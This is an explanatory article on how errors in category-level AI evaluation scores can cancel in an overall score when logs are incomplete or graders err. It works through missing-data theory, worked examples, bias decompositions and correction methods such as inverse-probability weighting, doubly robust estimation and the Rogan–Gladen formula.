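# Offsetting errors in overall scores computed from incomplete AI evaluation logs

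## What evaluation logs record and what goes missing

An AI evaluation runs a system on a set of tasks or prompts and summarizes the results as a single number, such as the share of coding tasks the system solves or the share of prompts on which it produces something harmful. Companies and governments rely on such numbers when they decide what to release, fund and deploy. Each number is computed from a log, which records the messages and tool calls in every run (one attempt by the system at one task), how the run ended and the grade it received. Many logs are incomplete because some runs are never graded, others stop at a time limit or fail with a network error, and some records are not kept.

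An overall score computed from an incomplete log can be right even when the figures for its parts are wrong. Suppose evaluators have grades for half of 1,000 runs and report a failure rate of 18%. The true rate may also be 18%, even though the same grades put one kind of task at twice its true failure rate and another at half. This happens when the overestimate and the underestimate are equally large after each kind of task is weighted in the average. They then cancel, and the overall score is the same as it would be with a complete log.

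A familiar complaint about averages is that they hide differences between groups. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, yet misclassified women with darker skin 34.7% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. The breakdown by group was correct, so publishing it solved the problem. When the log is incomplete, the breakdown may itself be wrong, and publishing it would then mislead people further.

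### From a run to a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, split an evaluation into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task instructions, any system prompt and the configuration of the scaffold, meaning the tools and prompts wrapped around the language model. During execution, the model writes a message, calls a tool and reads the result or error, repeating these steps until the agent judges that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The surrounding software, called the harness, then passes the submission to a grader, which may be a string match, a set of unit tests, a person or another language model. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision as well, because grading is often a source of variation itself. The overall score is then an average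 in which each category (a task type, a language, a kind of harm) counts in proportion to its share of the runs.

Even if a log recorded a grade for every run, those grades could still be wrong. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats every stage of the pipeline as a source of error. In the paper's test on 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences among three model graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the ratings, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

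Often an episode is never graded. In some interactive benchmarks, the grader starts only if the conversation ends in a particular way. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced a gap on a public leaderboard to episodes that never triggered the grader and that the software stored as failures.

Limits account for many more losses. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, allows caps on time, messages, tokens, model calls and cost. According to Inspect's *Setting Limits*, a run that reaches a cap still gets a score, "nearly always" that of an incorrect answer. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that timeouts ended more than half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The share ranged from 18% under the Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% under Claude Code. A longer time limit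 closed a 20-point gap between two scaffolds running GPT 5.4, so the gap was mostly due to speed rather than ability.

Limits also affect some categories more than others. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), 3.8% of runs reached a five-hour cap, including 6.4% of runs in the hardest tier and 3.1% in the easiest. The harness grades whatever files the agent has produced by the cut-off, and the timed-out runs averaged 20.7 points out of 100, against 33.2 for the rest. These averages do not distinguish agents that were stuck from agents that were slow.

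By default, the first service error aborts an Inspect evaluation. If evaluators choose to tolerate errors, the failed runs have no score in the log, as Inspect's *Handling Errors* explains. If a bug affects only certain inputs, retrying the failed runs gives those inputs extra chances to succeed. If the whole evaluation process crashes, the log lacks any finished runs that the software had not yet written to it. A separate buffer keeps those runs for only three days.

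Other gaps come from people's decisions. Reviewers may read only a sample of the transcripts, or only those that a filter or a user has flagged. Privacy rules, licences or size can keep a full trace out of an archive. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) recommends that publishers in this position at least record which fields they left out and why. It also describes researchers' habit of scoring their runs once and discarding the records, which leaves only the totals for anyone who later wants a breakdown. Burnell cites an analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results.

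Readers seldom learn how much data is missing from a score. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluation, and none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs alongside the headline score. In 31 of the audited entries, the code dropped such runs without a visible counter. In 11 it included catastrophic failures in the score, and in 9 it logged failures separately from the score.

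Dropping runs that lack a usable score, rather than counting them as incorrect, can change a result a good deal. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one error and one verdict from a model grader that the software could not parse. The reported accuracy is 1/2, because only two runs have a usable score. If the error occurred while the model was still working and the evaluator chose to grade its partial work, that run may be scored as incorrect, which would lower the accuracy to 1/3. Counting the unparsable verdict as incorrect too would give 1/4.

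It is useful to report an overall score with its graded fraction, the share of runs that received a real grade rather than a default value or no grade. But the graded fraction can overstate how much was graded. When Inspect averages repeated attempts at one task, it counts a task with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt as fully correct and fully scored.

### Why a grade is missing

How much harm a gap does depends on why the data are missing. The standard vocabulary goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), in which Rubin examined when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) quotes him urging statisticians to "explicitly consider the process that causes missing data". For evaluation logs, let Y be the true outcome of a run (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass), let R be 1 if the run has a grade and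 0 if not, and let X be everything else in the log, such as the category, the model and the transcript length.

Grades are *missing completely at random* when the chance of a grade depends on neither X nor Y, so that P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). A brief network outage that affects runs regardless of their content would qualify. The graded runs are then a smaller random sample of all the runs, so the missing grades reduce precision without adding bias. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) simulate this case in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* and give slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as its causes. Safety refusals are hard to accept as a cause in a safety evaluation, where a refusal depends on the prompt and is often the outcome that evaluators want to count.

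Under the weaker condition *missing at random*, the chance of a grade may depend on what the log records but not on the unseen outcome: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Suppose reviewers grade a random 80% of the coding runs and a random 20% of the web-browsing runs. The graded runs are still a fair sample within each category, so both category rates are sound. The plain average over graded runs, called the observed-only estimate, is skewed because it gives coding too much weight. This is the reverse of a correct total computed from wrong category rates. An evaluator who knows each category's true share of the runs can correct the average.

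If the chance that a grade is recorded still depends on Y after accounting for everything in X, the grades are *missing not at random*. This happens when a grading script crashes on malformed output and most of that output comes from failing runs. Qu and colleagues simulate an extreme version by choosing some benchmark items and deleting every incorrect answer to them. In such a log, even the success rate within a single category is wrong.

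Writers have used these terms loosely. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin's 1976 paper pairs "missing at random" with a separate condition, that the observed data are "observed at random", and does not mention "missing completely at random". They also show that Rubin's definition of "missing at random" concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, whereas most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The formulas above use the later, stricter definition and assume that runs are independent of one another.

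Evaluators cannot tell from the log alone whether grades are missing at random, as *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) states, because a test would have to compare the graded outcomes with the missing ones. Data can count against the stronger claim that grades are missing completely at random. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own abilities, lost 28% of the results from the model services in parts of one experiment. Its diagnostics compared the gaps with features such as model, domain and difficulty, and suggested that the loss was not purely random. One error measure fell by 72.9% on the complete cases, but by 55.5% when the missing results counted as incorrect. No check on recorded features could establish whether the outcomes themselves had also influenced which results went missing.

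When a run hits a limit, the log holds only partial information about its outcome, and statisticians call such an observation *censored*. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, write T\* for the step at which a run's outcome would be settled and C for the step at which an outside limit ends it. The log shows whichever comes earlier, min(T\*, C), and whether the outcome arrived in time. They consider a step budget fixed in advance fairly benign because, for a given task, the limit does not depend on when the outcome would have come. That assumption does not hold when a monitor halts runs because they look likely to fail.

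Whether a timeout counts as missing data depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is the share of tasks solved within an hour, a run still unsolved after an hour is a failure and nothing is missing. If it is the share the system could solve eventually, the outcome of that run is unknown. The robotics benchmark *PhAIL* (2026), which measures time to success, uses the second approach and records only that a timed-out attempt would have needed longer than the time allowed. Treating an unfinished run's outcome as known is convenient, but it is more worrying in tests for harmful behaviour, where a run that stopped before anything bad happened is easily logged as harmless.

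### A worked example

Let an evaluation have 1,000 runs in two categories, with grades for exactly half of each.

| Category | Runs | True failures | Graded runs | Failures among graded runs | Error in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 60 (10%) | 300 | 60 (20%) | +10 points |
| B | 400 | 120 (30%) | 200 | 30 (15%) | −15 points |
| All | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 500 | 90 (18%) | 0 |

Ordinary problems can produce numbers like these. In category A, a filter might flag every failure, so that reviewers grade all 60 and fill the rest of their quota with passes. In category B, most failing runs might crash the grading script, so that only 30 of the 120 failures are graded. Grades are missing not at random in both categories, which makes the measured failure rate too high in A and too low in B. The graded fraction is 50% in both, so comparing those fractions would not reveal the problem.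 A team that used the breakdown to decide where to direct its repairs would choose A, with a measured failure rate of 20% against B's 15%, even though B actually fails three times as often.

Each category has a weight w, which is its share of the runs, and an error e, which is its estimated rate minus its true rate. The *net error* is the sum of w × e, here 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0 points. The *gross error* is the sum of w × |e|, here 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 points. Net error is never larger in size than gross error, and the two are equal in size when no two categories have errors in opposite directions. In this example the net error is also the error of the observed-only estimate, because the same fraction of runs was graded in A and B, which leaves their weights unchanged.

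*Compensating errors* are errors of opposite sign that partly or wholly cancel. A gross error larger than the net error indicates that they are present. They can occur within a single category. For example, a grader that wrongly fails ten good runs and wrongly passes ten bad ones still produces the correct total.

The same log shows *one-sided bias* if the software fills the gaps with a default. If it stores every ungraded run as a failure, A appears to fail 60% of the time and B 57.5%, for an overall rate of 59%. Net and gross error are both 41 points. If it stores every ungraded run as a pass, A's rate is correct at 10%, but B's drops to 7.5% and the overall rate is 9%, with a net error of −9 points and a gross error of 9. Under either default, neither category's error offsets the other's, so the full error appears in the overall rate.

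*Dilution* is easy to mistake for compensation because both can make the overall score look accurate when a category's score is badly wrong. Suppose the grader scores 980 runs perfectly, but the failure rate for a category of 20 other runs, perhaps in a rare language, comes out 40 points too low. The overall failure rate is then 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points too low. Net and gross error are both 0.8 points in size because there is no opposite error. The overall error is small because the category contains only 2% of the runs.

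## How errors cancel in an average

In the worked example, the measured failure rate was 10 points too high in A and 15 points too low in B, yet the overall figure of 18% was correct. Survey statisticians have a short formula for the error that missing answers cause in an average. Applied to an evaluation log, the formula gives the condition under which the overall score is correct, and that condition is easy to break.

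### The covariance formula

As before, Y is 1 for a failing run and R is 1 for a graded one. The observed-only estimate is the number of graded failures divided by the number of graded runs. Dividing both numbers by the total number of runs turns this into avg(R × Y) / avg(R), where avg means the average over all runs, graded or not. The true rate is avg(Y). The error is the difference between the two:

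avg(R × Y) / avg(R) − avg(Y) = [avg(R × Y) − avg(R) × avg(Y)] / avg(R) = Cov(R, Y) / P(R = 1)

The numerator is the covariance between having a grade and failing. It is positive when failing runs are more likely than passing runs to have a grade, negative when they are less likely, and zero when the chances are equal. The denominator is the graded fraction. Meng (2018) derives this identity for surveys and administrative records in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. The identity is exact and needs no assumption about why data are missing, because the right-hand side only rearranges the left. It does assume that the recorded values are correct, so grading errors need a separate formula.

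Category A has 60 graded failures among 600 runs, so avg(R × Y) is 0.10. Half of the 600 runs are graded and a tenth of all 600 fail, so avg(R) × avg(Y) is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. The covariance is the difference, 0.05, and dividing it by the graded fraction of 0.5 gives an error of +10 points. Category B has 30 graded failures among 400 runs, so avg(R × Y) is 0.075, while avg(R) × avg(Y) is 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. The covariance is −0.075 and the error is −15 points. The whole log has 90 graded failures among 1,000 runs, so avg(R × Y) is 0.09. Since avg(R) × avg(Y) is also 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, the covariance and the error are both zero.

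Whether a run has a grade depends heavily on its outcome within each category, but not at all in the pooled log. In A, all 60 failing runs have a grade, but only 240 of the 540 passing runs do (44%). In B, 30 of the 120 failing runs have a grade (25%), compared with 170 of the 280 passing runs (61%). Across both categories, 90 of 180 failing runs and 410 of 820 passing runs have a grade, which is 50% in each case.

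Meng also splits the error into three factors: the correlation between R and Y, the standard deviation of Y, and the square root of (1 − f)/f, where f is the graded fraction. Meng calls the first factor the *data defect correlation*. It is about 0.33 in A, about −0.33 in B and zero overall.

An older version of the formula uses probabilities instead of a finished data set. In *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity*, Bethlehem (2012) assumes that each member of a population has some chance of answering a survey. The expected bias is approximately the covariance between that chance and the answer, divided by the average chance. It disappears if everyone is equally likely to respond, or if the chance of responding is unrelated to the answer. A low response rate does not itself create bias, but it raises the maximum possible bias. At a response rate of 60%, Bethlehem puts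 that maximum at 0.82 standard deviations of the answer. For a Dutch web survey that about 170,000 of 12.8 million adults chose to complete, it is 8.6 standard deviations. An evaluation team that reads only the few transcripts a filter has flagged is in a situation more like the web survey than the survey with a 60% response rate.

Nobody can calculate the data defect correlation from the recorded cases alone, as *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out for surveys. Evaluators can't tell whether grades are missing at random for the same reason. A team looking at the 500 grades in the example could not tell that the total was right or that both category rates were wrong.

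### Wrong rates and wrong weights

Evaluators seldom grade the same fraction of every category, although they did in the example. When the fractions differ, the overall score can be wrong for a second reason.

Demographers met this problem when they compared the crude rates of populations with different age structures. As *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) recounts, Kitagawa in 1955 split the difference between two such rates into a part due to the age-specific rates and a part due to the age structures. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) states a general form, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, for any difference between two averages. If one population is the graded runs and the other is all the runs, the difference is the error of the observed-only estimate:

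overall error = Σ ŵ(m − μ) + Σ (ŵ − w)μ

For each category, w is its share of all runs, ŵ is its share of the graded runs, μ is its true failure rate, and m is its measured failure rate. The first sum, the *rate part*, comes from errors in the measured failure rates. The second, the *mix part*, comes from giving categories the wrong weights. In the worked example, ŵ equals w, so the mix part is zero. The rate part therefore equals the net error, which is also zero.

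When grades are missing at random given the category, the rate part is zero apart from chance, and only the mix part is left. In the earlier case, reviewers grade 80% of the coding runs and 20% of the browsing runs at random. If the two categories are equally large, and coding runs fail 10% of the time and browsing runs 30%, then coding makes up 80% of the graded runs and the estimated failure rate is 14% instead of 20%.

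The two parts can also cancel each other. Here is another log of the same 1,000 runs, with the same true rates as in the worked example:

| Category | Runs | True failure rate | Graded runs | Failures among graded runs | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 10% | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| B | 400 | 30% | 300 | 78 | 26% |
| All | 1,000 | 18% | 500 | 90 | 18% |

A log like this could arise if reviewers gave priority to B because they thought it riskier, while a fault in the grading script lost some failing runs in both categories. Both measured rates are 4 points too low, so the rate part is −4 points. B makes up 60% of the graded runs but 40% of all runs. Because B fails more often, the mix part is −0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = +4 points, which cancels the rate part, so the total is again correct.

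This kind of cancellation is hard to find because no two categories have errors in opposite directions. It is also easy to undo by accident. An analyst who noticed that B was over-represented would restore the proper weights and get 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 26 = 14%. The reweighting is correct, but it removes only the error from the category mix and leaves the overall score 4 points too low. A better method can therefore make the overall score less accurate, and a team that judged its methods by that score alone would go back to the raw average.

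The share of an error assigned to each part depends on a convention. Multiplying the rate errors by the true weights and the weight errors by the measured rates instead would give the same sum but generally a different split. Kitagawa's own version avoids the choice by treating the two populations symmetrically.

### Bias and variance

So far the errors have all been systematic. Graded runs are also subject to chance, since another set of runs would have given slightly different rates. A confidence interval allows for chance only. For a measured rate m from n graded runs, the usual 95% interval is m ± 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n). In the worked example this gives:

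| Category | Measured rate | 95% interval | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 15.5% to 24.5% | 10% |
| B | 15% | 10.1% to 19.9% | 30% |
| All | 18% | 14.6% to 21.4% | 18% |

The overall interval, about ±3.4 points, contains the true rate, but both category intervals miss it by a wide margin. A reader would probably trust B's interval about as much as the overall one, because B's is only a little wider.

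Independent chance errors partly average out, so the standard error of the overall rate is 1.7 points, smaller than the 2.3 points for A and 2.5 for B. Biases cancel only when they have opposite signs, as they do here, where A's bias raises the overall rate by 6 points and B's lowers it by 6. If both biases had been upward and the same size, the overall rate would have been 12 points too high, with about the same standard error.

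More data of the same kind would not correct the errors in the category scores. Suppose the team ran the evaluation 100 times with the same filter and the same faulty script. Category A would then have 30,000 graded runs and an interval of 19.5% to 20.5%, still centred on 20%. The true rate of 10% would be about 43 standard errors from the estimate, up from about 4. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (Kim and Wang, 2018) gives the general result. If selection is random, the mean squared error is (1 − f)σ²/n, where f is the graded fraction, σ² is the variance of the outcome and n is the number of observations, so the error shrinks as n grows. If selection depends on the outcome, the error approaches a level determined by f and the strength of that dependence. Grading the missing half of the original 1,000 runs would remove the error entirely.

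Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In a survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates a correlation of only about −0.005 between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, an estimate from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, has the same mean squared error as one from a simple random sample of about 400. Selection is far stronger in the worked example, where the same calculation shows that the 300 graded runs in A give an estimate about as accurate as one from nine runs chosen at random.

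*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) shows the effect in practice by comparing two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with an outside count from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One survey, run through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. The other, from the Census Bureau, had about 75,000 responses a week and overestimated uptake by 14 points. The Facebook survey had narrower confidence intervals because of its size, even though its error was larger.

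Model graders can cause a similar problem even when every item has a grade. Messing ran simulated evaluations on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. Each evaluation used one model grader and one prompt wording, but the target was the average over three graders and five wordings. The usual 95% intervals covered the target reasonably often with 100 matches but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the extra matches narrowed each interval around the average for its own grader and wording.

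If the errors in A and B cancel exactly, the overall score is unbiased and the paradox does not apply. But exact cancellation is unlikely. If the two errors left a net error of 1 point, an interval of ±3.4 points would usually still contain the true rate. With 100 times as many runs, the interval would be about ±0.34 points and would nearly always exclude the true rate. A team could therefore check its method against the true rate in a small pilot, find no problem, and still get a wrong result at full scale.

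### Why the mix matters

The errors in A and B cancel because A makes up 60% of the runs. If A's share is a and the category errors stay the same, the overall error is 10a − 15(1 − a), or 25a − 15 points. This is zero only at a = 0.6, and each 10-percentage-point change in A's share moves the error by 2.5 points.

Suppose A falls to 30% of the runs and B rises to 70%, with nothing else changed. The true failure rate is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24%. The estimate is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 15 = 16.5%, which is 7.5 points too low. The true rate has risen from 18% to 24% because the system now faces more of the tasks it does badly. But the estimated rate has fallen from 18% to 16.5%, so anyone following the overall score would think the system had improved.

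With more categories, we should expect some cancellation. If an evaluation has 25 equally large categories whose errors are independent, have a standard deviation of 10 points, and are as likely to be positive as negative, the net error will typically be about 10/√25 = 2 points, while the gross error will be about 8. An evaluation with many categories can therefore have a fairly accurate overall score and inaccurate category scores without any great coincidence. But if the errors are not independent because one cause shifts every category in the same direction, as when the software stores all timeouts as failures, adding categories does not reduce the net error.

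### When the grader makes mistakes

A complete log can give the same result if the grader errs in both directions. It is easier here to count passes, so let θ be the true pass rate. The grader's sensitivity, q1, is the share of truly passing runs that it passes, and its specificity, q0, is the share of truly failing runs that it fails. The pass rate it reports is, on average,

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

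The first term is the passing runs it recognizes, and the second is the failing runs it passes by mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, both start from this relation, which comes from the study of imperfect medical tests. Subtracting θ gives the bias, (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1), which is simply the wrong passes minus the wrong failures, each as a share of all runs. They are equal when the true pass rate is

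θ* = (1 − q0) / ((1 − q0) + (1 − q1))

When the true pass rate is below θ*, the grader overstates it, because there are enough failing runs that wrong passes outnumber wrong fails. Above θ*, the grader understates it. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a grader that passes 30% of failing answers and fails 10% of passing ones, so θ* is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. If the true pass rate is 75%, then of 1,000 runs, 750 should pass and the grader wrongly fails 75 of them, while 250 should fail and it wrongly passes 75 of them. These errors cancel, so the grader reports the correct pass rate even though it misgrades 15% of the runs.

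Now let the same grader score two categories of 1,000 runs each, with true pass rates of 95% and 55%:

| True pass rate | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 15 | 87% |
| 55% | 55 | 135 | 63% |
| 75% (both) | 150 | 150 | 75% |

One category's reported rate is 8 points too low and the other's is 8 points too high, so the average is exactly right. The grader has the same error rates in both categories. The reported rates are off in opposite directions only because one true rate is above 75% and the other is below it. The reported rates are also closer together than the true ones, because the grader multiplies any true difference by q0 + q1 − 1. Here that factor is 0.6, so a gap of 40 points becomes 24.

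If error rates differ between categories, the total is still correct whenever the whole evaluation has as many wrong passes as wrong failures. Uneven grading is a realistic worry. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that scores from model graders can become biased or unstable when a grader performs better on some parts of the evaluation than others. Chen and colleagues likewise describe model graders' errors as systematic rather than random.

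Real graders' errors seldom cancel exactly. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as graders, finds that 60–65% of the mistakes made by its three best graders are wrong answers marked correct. Of every 100 mistakes, 60 to 65 raise the score and 35 to 40 lower it, so the total is too high by 20 to 30 answers. The other 70 to 80 mistakes cancel out and don't show in the total.

Other graders err almost entirely in one direction. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark for language models, compares model graders with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar miss violations more often than they wrongly flag acceptable answers, and ChatGPT does the reverse. Fanar's missed violations outnumber its false alarms by roughly 14 to 1 under one prompt and 20 to 1 under another, so few of its errors cancel. Its safety filter also blocked grading for a disproportionate number of the violating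 answers. If an analyst drops those cases, the measured violation rate falls further. With a grader like ChatGPT, which flags too much, losing violating cases would have counteracted the grader's error.

The ratio of a grader's false alarms to its misses depends on how many runs truly pass. Harmful behaviour is usually rare, so most runs in a safety evaluation can produce a false alarm and few can produce a miss. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) simulates this for disease tests, with true rates from 0.1% to 99.9%. The gap between the observed and the true rate depends mostly on specificity when the condition is rare and on sensitivity when it is very common. If a grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, its false alarms and misses balance when about 9% of answers are violations. If only 1% are violations, it reports about 1.9%, nearly double the true rate. *Measuring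 the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that content moderation has the same kind of break-even rate. A grader tested on a set in which half the answers are violations can therefore have a small net error there and a large one on ordinary traffic.

### When cancellation is harmless

Cancellation does no harm if people use only the overall figure. A team that wants to know how many of its 1,000 finished runs failed, perhaps to budget for repairing the work by hand, gets the correct count of 180. The same method will work for the next batch if the mix of tasks, the system and the pattern of missing or mistaken grades all stay the same. Those conditions are hard to meet when the purpose of the evaluation is to guide changes to the system.

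Offsetting errors are most clearly harmful when decisions concern individual categories. In the grading example, a rule that released the system only for categories with a reported pass rate of at least 90% would withhold it from the category with a true pass rate of 95%. A rule that blocked categories below 60% would allow the one with a true rate of 55%, because its reported rate is 63%. The correct average of 75% would not help with either decision.

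Comparisons between models can go wrong even when the tasks are identical and the current model's overall score is exactly right. In the log with missing grades, evaluators catch every failure in A but only a quarter of those in B, so in effect each failure in A counts twice in the overall score and each failure in B counts half. Suppose the developers have two candidate replacements, and the same pattern of grading applies to both. The first reduces the failures in B from 120 to 80, which lowers the true failure rate from 18% to 14%. Its log has 60 failures from A and 20 from B among 500 graded runs, or 16%. The second reduces the failures in A from 60 to 30, which lowers the true rate to 15%. Its log has 30 failures from each category, or 12%. The developers would choose the second candidate, even though its true failure rate is higher.

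If a model grader has the same error rates for every model, the models' overall scores stay in the right order, though with Lee and colleagues' figures a true gain of 10 points would appear as 6. If the error rates differ between models, the order can be wrong. Suppose one model's wrong answers are especially persuasive, and the grader passes 50% of them instead of 30%. With a true pass rate of 70%, that model would score 78% and overtake a model whose true pass rate and score are both 75%. Lee and colleagues warn that some reported advances may be artefacts of this kind. They correct for the grader's errors with a formula, but it requires estimates of both error rates.

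The errors in the grading example also no longer fully cancel when the mix of runs changes. If the easier category shrinks from half of the runs to a fifth, the true pass rate falls from 75% to 63%, but the grader's results give about 68%. Deployed systems are especially prone to this problem because users decide which tasks arrive and in what proportions.

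## Correcting a score for missing grades and grader mistakes

Evaluators can often correct a biased score without grading every run. If grades are missing, they can give more weight to graded runs of the kinds that reviewers graded least often, or predict the missing grades. If the grader is unreliable, they can measure its mistakes on a sample that people have labelled and adjust the score for them. Each correction assumes that some pattern in the runs with good data also holds in the runs without it. If that assumption is wrong, the corrected score can be further from the truth than the raw one.

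### Weighting and predicting missing grades

*Inverse-probability weighting* counts each graded run as 1/π runs, where π is the probability that a run of its kind receives a grade. In an earlier example, reviewers graded a random 80% of coding runs, which fail 10% of the time, and a random 20% of browsing runs, which fail 30% of the time. Suppose there are 500 runs of each kind. The 400 graded coding runs include 40 failures, each counted as 1.25 runs, for a total of 50. The 100 graded browsing runs include 30 failures, each counted as 5 runs, for a total of 150. The estimated failure rate is therefore 200 in 1,000, or 20%, which matches the true rate. The unweighted average over graded runs was 14%.

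The weights are right only if grades are missing at random within each kind of run. Every kind must also have some chance of being graded, preferably not a tiny one. A graded run that had only a 1% chance counts as 100 runs, so a few unusual runs can dominate the score.

Another approach is to fit a model to the graded runs that predicts the outcome from what the log records, and then average its predictions over all runs. If the model predicts failure rates of 10% for coding and 30% for browsing, and the runs are split evenly between the two, the overall rate is 20%. This avoids large weights, but any systematic mistake in the model carries over into the score.

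*Doubly robust estimation* combines the two. If m is the predicted chance that a run fails, the estimate is

avg(m) + avg[(R/π) × (Y − m)]

Both averages are over all runs, and ungraded runs contribute zero to the second one. Kim (2026) explains in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that the estimate is valid if either the predictions or the probabilities are correct. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a 10% failure rate for every run, or 100 failures in all. The graded coding runs fail as often as predicted. The graded browsing runs include 30 failures where the model predicted 10, and the 20 extra failures, multiplied by 5, bring the total back to 200. Suppose instead that the predictions are right but the evaluator wrongly sets π to 0.5 for every run. The graded runs fail exactly as often as predicted, so the correction is zero despite the wrong weights.

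Evaluators who choose at random which runs people will review know π because they set it. The estimate then remains valid even if the predictions are poor, which is why Kim argues for planning reviews in advance.

The results are less reassuring when evaluators have to estimate both parts. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) simulated evaluations in which the raters and the content differed from the intended population and some raters dropped out. Their predictions were ratings from a language model told to answer as a person with particular characteristics. In one test, with real conversations and simulated ratings from 1 to 100, the plain average was off by 1.3 points and inverse-probability weighting by 25.5. Their best doubly robust method was off by about 0.5, and its 95% intervals contained the true mean 93% of the time. On a second set of conversations,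 rated for harm, its intervals contained the true mean 86% of the time, compared with only 32% for a more conventional doubly robust method that estimates two sets of probabilities and divides one by the other.

In the study's fully synthetic data, some simpler methods appeared to improve as more raters dropped out. The dropouts had moved the average of the remaining ratings closer to the intended population's average, so one sampling bias was offsetting another. Guerdan and colleagues call the improvement coincidental, and it did not occur in the two tests based on real conversations.

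### When the gaps depend on the outcome

None of these methods corrects the category failure rates in the worked example if the evaluator uses only each run's category. Reviewers graded half of the runs in A and half in B, so every graded run gets a weight of 2. The 60 graded failures in A count as 120 out of 600, or 20%, and the 30 in B count as 60 out of 400, or 15%. The true rates are 10% and 30%. A model that predicts failure from the category gives the same wrong rates, and because its predictions match the graded runs on average, the doubly robust estimate is the same too. The overall score is still the correct 18%, so comparing it with the true overall rate would not reveal that the category rates are wrong.

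In both categories, the grades are missing not at random. In *Comment*, Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) describe the standard setting for doubly robust estimation as one where data are missing at random. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) states that without such an assumption, the observed data alone generally provide no "strongly robust" estimate of the average for the missing cases.

Knowing why grades are missing can make a score much easier to correct. In A, a filter flagged all 60 failures. Reviewers graded every flagged run and 240 of the other 540. If the log records the flag, and reviewers picked the unflagged runs at random, the evaluator can give each graded flagged run a weight of 1 and each graded unflagged run a weight of 540/240 = 2.25. The 60 failures then count as 60, the 240 passes count as 540, and the estimated failure rate is the true 10%. Given both the category and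 the flag, the grades in A are missing at random.

Correcting B's score requires grading a few of the missing runs. Recording the crashes would not be enough, because no crashed run has a grade and its weight would be 1/0. Suppose reviewers grade a random 20 of the 200 ungraded runs in B by hand. Of those 200, 90 are failures, so the reviewers should find about 9, each of which counts as 10 runs. Adding these 90 to the 30 failures already in the log gives 120 out of 400, or 30%. The standard error is about 5 points. The original estimate of 15% had a narrower interval, but it excluded the true rate of 30%.

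### Correcting for known error rates

For a grader that makes mistakes, the oldest correction reverses the bias formula from the previous section. If p is the pass rate the grader reports, q1 its sensitivity and q0 its specificity, the *Rogan–Gladen estimate* of the true pass rate is

(p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the pass rate that the grader would report if every answer were wrong. Dividing by the denominator then restores the gap between high and low scores, which grader mistakes shrink.

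The grader in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The formula corrects its reported 87% to (0.87 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.95 and its reported 63% to (0.63 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.55, which are the true rates.

Evaluators estimate the two error rates from a *calibration set*, a group of answers with both a human label and a verdict from the grader. Lee and colleagues simulated this with 200 calibration answers and 1,000 others. Their 95% intervals contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals around the raw score almost always missed the true rate, except at the few pass rates where the grader's errors nearly cancelled.

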